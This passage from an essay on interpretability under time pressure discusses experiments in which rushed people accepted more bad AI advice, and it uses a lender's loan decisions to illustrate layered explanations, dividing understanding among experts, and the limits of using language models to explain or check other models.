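Advice was particularly valuable to people in a hurry, since their accuracy without it was only 51%. But people who saw the advice first accepted much more of the bad advice when they had timers (p = 0.008). People with and without timers got the same kind of explanation, which was easy to check against the rules, so many of the people with timers probably didn't check it.

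In an earlier experiment, 159 people worked alternately with and without timers. They accepted more bad advice with timers, but the increase was not significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after the timers were removed. Similarly, loan officers who are rushed during a busy month may keep skimming explanations after the workload drops.

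Asking people to answer before seeing the advice added about 14 seconds per puzzle in the larger experiment, so it makes sense to do it selectively. Among people who tended to accept bad advice, accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure was 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. These accuracy figures come from an exploratory analysis of logic puzzles, and loan officers might behave differently.

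### Systems too complex to understand in time

Some systems may be so complex that nobody can understand them in any useful amount of time. Someone who read one of a large language model's parameters every second would need almost 32 years to read a billion of them, and would probably learn nothing about why the model refused a loan. If understanding a model requires reading its parameters like this, it is already impossible, and adding a time limit makes little difference.

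This is a good objection to demanding complete understanding, but the workshop's definition requires less. The difficulty is giving people even this limited understanding before their deadlines.

A lender can prepare explanations in layers. The applicant might get two reasons and one change that would have led to approval, the officer might also see how much each input contributed, and the auditor would get the complete file. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, recommends explanations of individual decisions for users and of the whole model for developers. The shortest layer risks being the least accurate. Ward, in *Interpretability evaluation*, notes that developers may have to balance how easy an explanation is to follow against how faithful it is to the model. A layer works only if what it includes is true, and somebody with access to the complete file has to check that.

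People can also divide the work among experts. Pilots don't know every line of the collision-avoidance software, and a loan applicant could rely on an auditor who has studied the lender's decision trees for months. The applicant then knows only that somebody else understands the system. That may be enough to decide whether to trust the lender, but the applicant won't learn why their own application failed unless the auditor can answer before the deadline.

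Dividing the work can also leave gaps. The lender's analysts may fully understand the first-year score, and its managers may fully understand the five-year loans, without anyone comparing the two. A lender that relies on several experts needs to make one of them responsible for checking how the parts fit together.

AI systems may be able to explain other AI systems much faster. A language model could read the trees' documentation, test altered applications and answer an officer's question in seconds. But people can't judge its explanations by how convincing they are. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on an AI system's predictions. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, and people's decisions were no more accurate overall.

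Researchers have also tried to automate the checking by using models instead of people as predictors. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the gain in a second model's accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people. But a language model in this role may not use the explanation at all, as the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability: LLM Simulators Can Bypass Explanations* (2026) indicates. A model that has learned a lot about credit might predict most refusals from the applications alone, and would do just as well with a meaningless explanation.

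The results also depend on which model makes the predictions. *Would this change your answer?* used five different predictors to test explanations from two models. The original explanations didn't help any of the predictors. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, the new explanations helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones less accurate, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong. It isn't obvious which of the five predictors a loan officer most resembles. People and models often made different predictions in Hong and Roth's experiment, so a lender should test at least a sample of explanations on its own officers.

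Checking an explanation against the original system is safer when possible. The lender can resubmit an application with the change an AI assistant suggests, without anyone having to understand the assistant. This check doesn't work for claims about the lender's purpose or about who repays.

It also doesn't have to take up the applicant's time. Before the lender starts using the assistant, an auditor could spend a month testing 1,000 of its suggestions. If 970 of them lead to approval, the lender can print that figure in its letters, and an applicant can see in a few seconds how far to rely on the advice. The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever the lender retrained the trees.

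Some people will still run out of time. The lender could hold its offer open longer, or use the formula for decisions that people need to understand quickly. If it does neither, its system is not interpretable to those people, even if an auditor understands it well a month later.
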